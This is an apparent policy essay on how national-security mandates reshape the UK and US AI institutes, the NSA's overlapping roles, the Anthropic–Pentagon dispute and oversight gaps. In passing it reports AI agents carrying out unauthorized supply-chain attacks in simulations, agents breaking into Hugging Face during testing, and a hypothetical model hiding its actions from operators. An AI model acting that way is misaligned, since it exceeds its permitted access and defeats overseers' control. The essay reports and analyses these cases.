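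Britain's Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before Lutnick dropped "Safety" from the name of its American counterpart. A government can make this change without being hostile to testing, so the new American name is weak evidence that politics had damaged CAISI. The removals of Burns and Haugh are much stronger evidence, and Britain has had no comparable removals. But no British government has yet taken office wanting to undo its predecessor's AI policy, and the UK AISI has no legal powers of its own to rely on if one does.

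## How a national security mandate changes which risks are studied

Britain and the United States both removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. Officials said the new names described the work more accurately, while critics expected the institutes to stop studying harms that had little to do with national security. Securitization theory, from political science, describes what happens when a government starts treating a subject as a security matter.

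### How a subject becomes a security issue

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, the founders of what scholars call the Copenhagen School, set out the theory in *Security* (1998). Simplified, the process has four steps:

1. Someone with standing, such as a minister, declares that something threatens survival.
2. The speaker identifies what is in danger, which could be a nation, a way of life or the whole of humanity.
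3. An audience accepts the claim.
4. The government takes measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as acting in secret or skipping the usual debate.

A government can securitize a subject, meaning treat it as a security threat, whether the danger is real or imaginary. Securitization theory explains how officials come to handle a subject differently, so it can't show whether Anthropic's Mythos model was as dangerous as they feared.

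The third step is the hardest to apply. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, notes that Buzan and his colleagues gave only vague criteria for deciding when an audience has accepted a claim. Some scholars look for a change in policy, while others distinguish moral support from formal permission. In 2003, for example, Tony Blair had Parliament's formal agreement to invade Iraq but not the British public's moral support.

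### Who declared AI a threat, and to what

In 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, treat the statement as a clear case of securitization in which humanity is what must be saved. They studied 25 American texts from government, technical organizations and the press, and found that government texts used both the language of threat, which names an enemy and calls for urgent action, and the language of risk, which describes dangers that officials can manage through regulation.

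Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells labeled passages by subject in two U.S. documents on AI. In President Biden's 2023 executive order, 20.3% of the labels were "regulation" and 1.6% were "militarization." In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress, 3.3% were "regulation" and 10.7% were "militarization." The researchers think an institution's purpose shapes its language, and that the party in power may matter too.

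Of the texts the paper discusses, the one with the most military language, at 43.7%, came from the Congressional Research Service, which is not a security agency. That text was about AI and national security, so its topic may explain the wording as well as the institution does.

The thing to be protected has also changed. When Peter Kyle, then Britain's science secretary, announced the UK AISI's new name at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, he spoke mainly of protecting the country and its citizens. NSPM-11, President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, was meant to keep America's "technical overmatch" over its rivals, which makes a lead in AI itself part of what is protected. Companies helped to spread this idea. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Google used the language of national security and global competition when they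 advised the administration on its AI plan.

Congress did not vote on the 2026 testing program, so the program lacked the kind of formal permission that Parliament gave Blair. The AI companies were probably the most important audience, since a voluntary program works only if they cooperate.

The two countries differ on the fourth step. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells considered it ordinary politics when Biden required developers of very large models to report their training and test results, because drug and aircraft makers have similar duties. The American measures of 2026 went much further, with a classified threshold, an unpublished framework and a request that companies stop some mathematical research. The United States has therefore securitized AI's hacking abilities quite thoroughly. Britain has taken the first steps, but the UK AISI still publishes its findings, and no British minister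 has claimed comparable powers over the companies.

### What "AI security" means in each mandate

In NSPM-11, the White House defines AI security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, the three traditional aims of computer security. A spy who copies a model's file breaches confidentiality, a saboteur who corrupts its training data breaches integrity, and an attacker who overloads the servers breaches availability. But a model that is working as its developer intended can help a customer design a virus without breaching any of the three.

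The British government uses the word "security" much more broadly than NSPM-11 does. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the renamed institute would study "serious AI risks with security implications." His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. His definition mainly covers harm that AI might cause to people, whereas NSPM-11's covers threats from people to AI systems.

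The table shows how four official descriptions treat seven risks. "Not named" means that the description doesn't mention the risk, though the body may still work on it.

| Risk | UK AISI, 2023 | UK AISI since February 2025 | CAISI since June 2025 | NSPM-11's "AI security" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking with AI | Named | Named | Named | Only attacks on AI systems |
| Weapons | Named | Named | Named | Not named |
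| Theft of models | Named, as a weakness in safeguards | Not named | Not named | Covered by confidentiality |
| Loss of human control | Named | Named | Not named | Separate requirements |
| Bias | Named | Excluded | Only censorship and propaganda in Chinese models | Separate ban on "ideological bias" |
| Harm to users | Named, including psychological and privacy harms | Mainly crimes such as fraud | Not named | Only some, such as data leaks |
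| Effects on work | Foreword only | Not named | Not named | Not named |

The American institute's mandate before its renaming is harder to classify. The Commerce Department founded it to evaluate advanced models and write standards for their safety, which could have included almost any of these risks. The Congressional Research Service sees "an apparent shift" in American policy since Biden's order, from AI safety (such as aligning systems with human values) to protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks.

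Other countries also use the same words for different things. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) measured which words appeared close together in official texts from 2023 to 2025. "Safety" was most closely associated with "health" in EU texts and with "robustness" in US texts. The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was most closely associated with "stability." Word associations are weak evidence of what officials do, but they are a reason to be careful when two governments announce that they agree on AI safety.

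### What Britain dropped

Ministers denied that the UK AISI had changed direction. In the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), the government said the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on." Fortune (2025) reported that Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said it had focused on security from the start.

When the UK government launched the AI Safety Institute in 2023, it promised that the institute would explore "all the risks," from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. Its policy paper listed societal impacts as one of four priorities for evaluation, including biased outputs, discrimination, privacy and effects on democracy. The institute then hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead this work, according to its third progress report. Fifteen months after the launch, technology secretary Peter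 Kyle wrote that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

But the ministers were largely right about the rest. Hacking, weapons and loss of control were priorities in 2023 and remained so. The renaming also came with a new criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Fraud and child sexual abuse do a great deal of harm to ordinary people, and the 2023 paper had not listed either as a priority.

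Some research on society also continued. The AI Security Institute lists among its research areas how AI could influence people's views and how society can adapt as AI spreads through critical sectors, and Summerfield is still a research director. The institute seems to have kept the societal subjects it could connect with security, such as manipulation, and dropped those it could not, such as discrimination.

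In its later research agenda, the AI Security Institute explains this choice by saying that it selects risks that could both cause severe and widespread harm and threaten national security. A hiring tool that treats women slightly worse than men could affect millions of people, but it probably would not threaten national security.

The institute had hardly started to study AI's effects on work before it turned to security, so there was little work on the subject to drop. Michelle Donelan mentioned changes to labor markets in her 2023 foreword, but the institute's evaluation priorities did not include them. The contrast is sharper in the United States. "Employment" was one of the most central terms in the American texts that Guo and Zhang analyzed, which included Biden's order, but Trump's memorandum does not discuss AI's effects on jobs.

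### A count of published work

If a security mandate narrows the range of risks an organization studies, its publications should reflect that. The count below sorts publications by main subject. It covers the NSA's eight main AI documents from April 2024 to October 2026, seven CAISI reports and guides published since September 2025, and 12 of the UK AISI's 2026 updates.

| Main subject | NSA | CAISI | UK AISI |
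|---|---|---|---|
| Securing AI systems | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Hacking with AI | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Biology | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Copying of American models | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of control and model misbehavior | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| General assessments of models, and testing methods | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Bias, harm to users, effects on work | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 7 | 12 |

Two outputs count twice because two of the bodies issued them jointly. All five named models that CAISI assessed in these reports were Chinese. One of the general assessments also measured a foreign government's political censorship, which is a kind of bias.

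The sample is small, and the UK AISI's share for loss of control is probably too high because several of the updates came from its red team, which specializes in such problems. The NSA's tests of hacking ability are secret, so the public list makes hacking look like a minor interest of the agency.

Even so, the differences are meaningful. The NSA mostly tells organizations how to protect their AI, which fits its mission. The UK AISI, which has had "security" in its name since February 2025, publishes a lot on whether people can control AI. In July 2026 it described how it tests the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own models. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. In October the institute examined why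 Mythos 5 had attempted one in an incident during the institute's own work.

The institute's grants follow the same pattern. In February 2026 it announced funding for 60 projects on alignment, or making AI systems behave as people intend. The research it presented at the NeurIPS 2025 conference ranged from safeguards against misuse to loss of control (AI Security Institute, *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025*, 2025).

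Britain's security mandate has not pushed out everything except hackers and weapons, contrary to the strongest version of the critics' claim. A weaker version holds up better, because security bodies tend to study loss of control when it looks like an intrusion. An agent that breaks into a server is easy to recognize as a security incident. Officials could also lose control if a model gradually persuaded a ministry to rely on its advice, but that is harder to recognize as a security incident.

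### Trump's demand for controllable AI

NSPM-11 also contains evidence against the claim that a national security mandate narrows which risks are studied. The memorandum requires AI adopted by defense and intelligence agencies to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and directs the agencies to prioritize research on all four properties. It defines steerability as "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system" toward given objectives, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and correct it. Military commanders have good reason to want both, because a drone that pursued its own goal would be dangerous and would fail at its mission.

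The requirement covers only AI that the agencies use, so it would not have applied to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. It also concerns obedience to the chain of command, and a perfectly steerable system would carry out a bad order as reliably as a good one. The memorandum's separate requirement to respect constitutional rights matters for that reason.

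Trump also told the agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This makes sense in a war, when a supplier could otherwise switch off a military tool. It also shifts some control from the developer, which knows the model best, to the government. If a developer discovered that one of its models had started hiding its actions from its operators, it could withdraw the model from an ordinary customer at once, but it would need officials' approval to withdraw it from these agencies.

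Trump's memorandum is narrower than Biden's on harm that the government itself might do. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank, Biden's came with a framework that prohibited some uses of AI and required extra care for "high-impact" ones. Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum and its guidance. He kept general bans on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and ordered a new policy on AI use within 90 days. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), called the promises on civil liberties "lip service." That criticism is fair for general promises, but the new policy could still contain specific rules.

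### The critics' case

One of the two main arguments against the British renaming was that the institute was neglecting harms that already affect people. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" (*Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). The record supports him on bias. Kyle replied that his department was handling the subject elsewhere, chiefly through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI. But that program awards grants and does not test new models. If a new model tended to recommend lower salaries for women, the UK AISI might have access to it weeks before its release but no mandate to check for bias, and the researchers who do have that mandate would normally have to wait until the model was public.

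The second argument was that the institute would start to serve the military. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, saw the partnership with Dstl, the defense ministry's research arm, as a sign of a turn toward using frontier AI in defense, and warned that these models have security weaknesses of their own. Kyle described the partnership as assessing the scientific abilities of AI that could have both civilian and military uses. The institute's published work since then is about measuring and reducing risks, which doesn't support AI Now's prediction. But work for the defense ministry could be secret, so the public record doesn't rule it out.

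*Mutually Assured Deregulation* makes the broader criticism that security language narrows debate by turning policy choices with several reasonable answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival, so that regulation looks like surrender to China. This describes American politics in 2025 better than in 2026, when fear of AI-assisted hacking led the same administration to intervene in companies' launches. Security language can justify restricting AI as well as racing to develop it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells similarly argue that a country that treats AI-made biological weapons as a national threat may impose safeguards that protect everyone, while one that mainly wants to beat a rival may take more risks and make international agreements harder.

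### The defenders' case

Defenders of a narrow mandate say it brings money and cooperation, but the evidence that it brings money is weak. The UK AISI received its four-year funding settlement after it was renamed, but the previous government had already promised to maintain its funding. CAISI's budget was still small in late 2026, long after its renaming.

The argument about cooperation is somewhat stronger. In December 2026 the NCSC acted almost immediately on the institute's hacking results, which is easier when both bodies work on the same subject. But the institute had worked with the intelligence agencies since it was a taskforce, so the new name did not create the relationship. The name also did not guarantee access to models, since the White House asked companies in September 2026 to make the institute wait for theirs.

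The best argument for a narrow mandate is that limited staff and testing time should go to the most severe risks. Only a government can safely test for some weapons knowledge, and a dangerous ability may do harm within days of a model's release. Universities and journalists can test a public chatbot for bias by asking it thousands of questions, and the developer can correct the bias later. The UK AISI has about 100 technical staff and a few weeks to test each model, so it would be right to put weapons and loss of control first.

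That is an argument for prioritizing some risks over others, but Kyle went further and excluded bias. Having a few staff run standard bias tests on models the institute already holds would cost little and take almost nothing away from the work on weapons.

More than 125 British lawmakers back a campaign by the group ControlAI for the government to formally recognize superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a threat to national and global security (Fortune, 2026). Recognition would give security agencies more reason to study the risk of losing control of AI, but no more reason to study bias.

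Kyle's division of labor has also become harder to maintain. He had left bias to other teams in his own department, so one minister could oversee both their work and the institute's. In July 2026 the UK government announced that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, and it has since moved. The institute and the teams working on bias may therefore no longer answer to the same minister.

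## Who oversees the agencies, and where their tasks conflict

Lines of responsibility matter even more at the NSA, where one director is in charge of four jobs that can conflict. The agency defends military and classified networks, breaks into foreign ones, buys and uses AI models, and sets the threshold at which a model is considered dangerous enough for government review.

### One agency, four uses for a model

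The NSA's work with Anthropic's Mythos shows how closely defending networks and attacking them are connected. The agency was using the model to test American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to New York Times reporting that Defense One cited in August 2026. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) described an earlier report that the NSA was already using Mythos for offensive work and that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. The two accounts may describe the same project, since looking for a way into a foreign network is the first stage of breaking into it.

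Kosiba, the deputy director who wants access to "all the models," said that month the NSA was "going to take advantage of that." He promised that people would always check that the agency's use of AI complied with the law, but a lawful use can still conflict with another part of the NSA's work.

Suppose the NSA reviews a new model and finds that it can break into a popular brand of router. The staff who defend networks would want to tell the manufacturer, but the staff who hack foreign networks might prefer to say nothing because a ministry in Tehran uses the same router. Officials who want to buy the model would want its developer to preserve this ability, while those judging the model's danger would want the developer to block public access to it.

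It makes sense for the same agency to break into networks and test AI models. People who break into networks know which model abilities matter, and a separate testing body would have to learn this from them. But a developer that hands over an unreleased model can't tell who at the NSA will use it, because any rule keeping the agency's hackers away from models supplied for review would be in the unpublished framework.

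### Deciding whether to disclose a software flaw

The US government has a formal procedure for one of these conflicts, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. An "equity" is an agency's interest in a flaw, such as wanting to fix it or to use it against a foreign target. The White House published the charter for the process in November 2017. It sets out five steps:

1. An agency finds a flaw that the public doesn't know about. It reports the flaw to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret.
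2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day. Those with an interest have five business days to agree or object.
3. Agencies that disagree have seven business days to settle the matter among themselves.
4. If they can't, a review board decides. Its members come from about ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Homeland Security and the CIA. An agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council.
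5. If the decision is to disclose, the government normally tells the software's maker within seven business days. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the agencies reconsider it every year.

Keeping a software flaw secret can harm the public. The NSA reportedly exploited one in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. Someone stole and published the agency's tool for exploiting it, and in May 2017 attackers used that tool to spread WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organizations had not installed it.

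The government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in fiscal 2023, 10 of them after reconsidering cases from earlier years. It did not publish how many it kept secret, so the public can't work out what share of the flaws it reviewed were disclosed.

AI will probably strain this system. Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in testing, and a board that meets about once a month can't debate thousands of cases. The charter exempts flaws that an agency can't disclose because of an agreement with a private partner, so a badly written contract with an AI developer could exempt the flaws that the developer's model finds. It is also unclear whether a trick for getting past a model's safeguards counts as a flaw under the charter. If it doesn't, the NSA could use such a trick without consulting any other agency.

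### How a contract dispute became a security case

The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so Secretary of War Pete Hegseth oversees an agency that evaluates AI models while his department negotiates with the companies that make them. One of those negotiations went badly in 2026.

Intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon had accepted these limits, given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance for its facilities and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. In fall 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those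 two. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would label the company a supply chain risk or possibly use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make it provide Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both indispensable and a danger to national security. When the deadline came, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company.

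The NSA kept using Anthropic's technology despite the Pentagon's dispute with the company. By April it had access to Mythos, while government lawyers were arguing in court that the company's tools threatened national security (Axios). The agency had obtained exemptions that allowed the Pentagon's own experts to work with the model.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws:

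- In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, denied it a fair process and violated the law that Hegseth had relied on. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.
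- In Washington, a panel of the federal appeals court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. According to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the majority thought the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work.

The majority's fear is hard to reconcile with the California record, which showed that Anthropic had no access to Claude once it was running in a national security system. Two of the Washington judges stressed at the May hearing that AI models are unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But that is true of every developer's models, so it can't explain why only Anthropic got the label.

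The Pentagon has a better argument about control. Joel Thayer, a lawyer who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, wrote that the California ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). A commander can't rely on a tool whose supplier might object halfway through an operation. This is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Judge Lin said the department was free to do, but it doesn't justify forbidding a defense contractor to use Claude for work unrelated to the military.

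The Pentagon can still remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defense work, but on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings favoring the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

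### How export controls reached the NSA

The Commerce Department's action affected the NSA despite the agency's exemptions. An official told Axios that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause its June releases and sent the export control letter when that failed. The letter required a license even for some transfers inside the United States.

A week later the NSA told some analysts that they would lose Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). A US official told The Economist's defense editor that the agency's red teams had also lost access. Their permission to use Mythos had come through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The NSA may have kept some earlier versions. The administration later lifted the restrictions that had affected the agency's access.

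The official who spoke to Axios had said the new models should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, but the controls took Mythos away from some of the people doing that work. CISA, a civilian agency, got full access to the first version of Mythos only around 10 June, nearly two months after the first reports that the NSA had it, and still lacked clear guidance from the White House (DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*).

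There is no public evidence that the Pentagon's dispute caused the export controls or changed the NSA's judgment of any model. But within four months, one company faced a contract ban, a security label and export controls from the same administration. Other developers could reasonably wonder whether refusing a customer's terms would affect their next review.

### NSPM-11's contract rule

President Trump made part of the Pentagon's position general policy on 5 June. In NSPM-11, the White House told defense and intelligence agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies bans companies from disabling or changing military AI systems without approval. The contract rule also covers subcontractors.

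The law firm Crowell & Moring reads the rule as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). Officials will probably use it that way, but the text is less clear. Anthropic's two limits were only promises in a contract. The company couldn't enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it had no power to disable anything. Officials would need to rely on another policy, such as the one calling for the best models to reach national security staff "without delay."

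Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year, including for testing a company's models or sharing threat intelligence with it. This gives officials who buy AI models some control over those who test them. Suppose the Pentagon ended its contracts with the developer of Heron, the imaginary model, over a dispute about terms. If the NSA tested the company's models under a contract, its testers would need a waiver, probably from the same secretary who ended the other contracts. A voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 may not need a contract, in which case it could continue. Officials must report each waiver to two White House advisers, but the memorandum doesn't require them to tell Congress.

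### The precedent of Dual_EC_DRBG

The NSA both breaks codes and protects them, and suspicion about these two jobs has before now damaged a civilian agency, NIST. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods of generating random numbers, which computers need to make encryption keys. The NSA had promoted one of the methods, Dual_EC_DRBG.

The method uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, and a secret number, s. It is easy to multiply a point by a number but practically impossible to work backward from the result to the number. The possible weakness works like this:

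1. The method multiplies Q by s and outputs the x-coordinate of the resulting point, leaving out 16 bits.
2. It also multiplies P by s. The x-coordinate of that result becomes the next secret number.
3. Suppose that whoever chose the points picked a number d and made P equal to d × Q. An attacker who knows d can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits and so recover the point s × Q.
4. The attacker multiplies that point by d. Since d × s × Q equals s × P, the x-coordinate is the next secret number, and the attacker can predict everything the method produces from then on.

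Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. Nobody has publicly shown that the NSA knows d. But in 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden described an NSA effort to influence encryption standards, and The New York Times linked it to Dual_EC_DRBG. Reuters then reported that the agency had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product.

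NIST advised people to stop using the method that September and removed it from the standard in 2015. An outside panel told NIST to employ enough cryptographers of its own to judge the NSA's advice and, if necessary, reject it. In 2016 NIST published the principles it follows in developing standards, including public review of drafts, and explained how it works with the NSA. The law still requires NIST to consult the NSA.

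This reform relied on people outside the government. Shumow and Ferguson could find the problem because NIST had published the method, including P and Q. If the NSA's AI benchmark had a weakness that suited its hackers, such as ignoring a kind of attack they use, no outside researcher would notice.

### Who can check the agencies

Checking secret work therefore falls mostly to people who have permission to see it.

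| Overseer | What it can see | Main limits | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| House and Senate intelligence committees | Classified programs and detailed budgets | Members rely on agency briefings and can't repeat secrets | Some hearings, bills and reports |
| Inspectors general | Nearly all of their own agency's records | The president can dismiss them | Summaries, usually twice a year |
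| US courts | Evidence in a particular case | Someone must have grounds to sue, and judges often defer on security | Most rulings, some with passages removed |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor | Most agencies' records | Intelligence agencies can withhold material on their core work | Most reports |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Classified material from MI5, MI6 and GCHQ | Ministers can withhold some information, and the prime minister can remove passages from reports | Edited reports |
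| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Warrants for surveillance and hacking | Mainly checks legality | Annual reports |

None of these overseers is well placed to judge whether a benchmark is any good. That takes AI experts, and the committees have few of them. The NSA's inspector general could still find out whether staff followed the rules for handling an unreleased model, and a court could decide whether officials had punished a company illegally.

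Some of the overseers have lost independence. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals illegal but did not reinstate the officials. In Britain the Intelligence and Security Committee complained in 2025 that its staff depended on the Cabinet Office, part of which the committee oversees.

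Members of the public can request documents from both the NSA and CAISI under the US Freedom of Information Act. However, a 1959 law lets the NSA withhold information about its staff, organization and activities even when it isn't classified, and the agency can also refuse to confirm that a document exists. CAISI can withhold companies' trade secrets. Britain's Freedom of Information Act does not cover GCHQ, and other public bodies can refuse to release information that came from it. A researcher could therefore ask how much the UK AISI spends on contractors but would probably not get its correspondence with the NCSC.

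### Whether cleared overseers are enough

EPIC criticized NSPM-11's general promises on civil liberties and noted that the memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens," although the Constitution also protects noncitizens in the United States. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting these rights, so the people using the AI are the first to judge whether they are using it properly.

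Defenders of the agencies reply, largely correctly, that cleared overseers see more of the NSA than the public sees of many civilian bodies. The intelligence committees can look up the AISC's budget, which outsiders can't estimate to within a factor of 50. They could also ask the NSA whether it has quietly slowed any launches, as VandeHei reported. Civilian status has not kept CAISI transparent, since officials paused its public reports in June.

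But overseers with full access can still misunderstand what they learn. A US official told The Economist's editor that Senator Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had misunderstood what General Rudd told him about Mythos and the classified systems. The official had an interest in making the story less alarming, but if a senior overseer can't get a reliable account of such an important AI test, other members probably know less.

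Secrecy also limits what overseers can do with what they know. Before 2013 the intelligence committees knew that the NSA was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. Senator Ron Wyden, a committee member who objected, could not tell the public, even when the director of national intelligence gave him a false answer about it at an open hearing. Congress ended the program only in 2015, under public pressure that followed Edward Snowden's disclosure of it two years earlier.

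Congress may soon find it harder to get information from companies too. On 20 November 2026, Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House about any request from Congress concerning their work with the executive branch, and to withhold communications that officials consider privileged (Higham, 2026, *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress*). A contractor that disobeys could lose its contracts. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January.

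If Heron's developer had federal contracts and a House committee asked whether the NSA had delayed the model, the company would have to notify the White House first. Officials might then tell it to keep the NSA's messages secret, and it would have to choose between losing its contracts and being held in contempt of Congress. Tillipman (2026) describes this dilemma in *Trump’s new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress’ oversight authority*. The executive order matters especially for AI because the companies have their own records of the reviews, which Congress could otherwise compare with the NSA's account.

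### Testing the proposed remedies

The most drastic remedy is to separate the NSA's intelligence and defensive work. In 2013 a panel appointed by President Obama recommended moving the defensive work to another agency, but the NSA combined the two more closely in its NSA21 reorganization. France, where ANSSI handles defense separately, shows that this can work. But the United States would have to divide a small number of experts just as AI is making both jobs more urgent, and a new agency would take years to match the NSA.

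Moving only the decision would be easier. The NSA could keep running the tests, while a board that included Commerce and CISA set the threshold and voted on which models were covered. Agencies with opposing interests already decide secret cases together when they choose whether to disclose software flaws. But the NSA runs the secretariat for that process, and the public never learns how many flaws the government keeps secret. A board for AI models should have its secretariat elsewhere and publish how often it overrules the NSA.

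The NSA could also adopt a rule separating its testers from its hackers and buyers. Staff could then only test a model supplied for review, and the agency would need a separate agreement to use it against foreign networks. According to leaked details of the August framework, reviewers' access is already logged, so the inspector general could check the logs for violations, though developers would still have to trust the findings.

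None of this would protect a company that the administration wanted to punish. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz both want Congress to take a larger part. Nguyen, the former NSA official whose clearance Gabbard revoked, proposes that Congress write the memorandum's main safeguards into law, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, and fund independent evaluation. He points out that nobody has settled who decides which uses are lawful. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks the memorandum changes less than its language suggests, but warns that accountability works only if those in charge respect the limits on their power.

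Horowitz's warning applies to a law as well, but a law has advantages over a memorandum. A president can't repeal a law alone, and companies can rely on it in court if Congress gives them the right to sue. The California lawsuit, for example, forced the government to produce its four-page justification. A useful law could forbid officials to change a model's review because of a contract dispute, let developers appeal to someone outside the Pentagon, and require agencies to report every NSPM-11 waiver to the intelligence committees. It should also protect companies that answer Congress's questions about a review. Congress would probably need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto, so the reporting requirements have the best chance of passing soon, perhaps as part of the annual defense bill.
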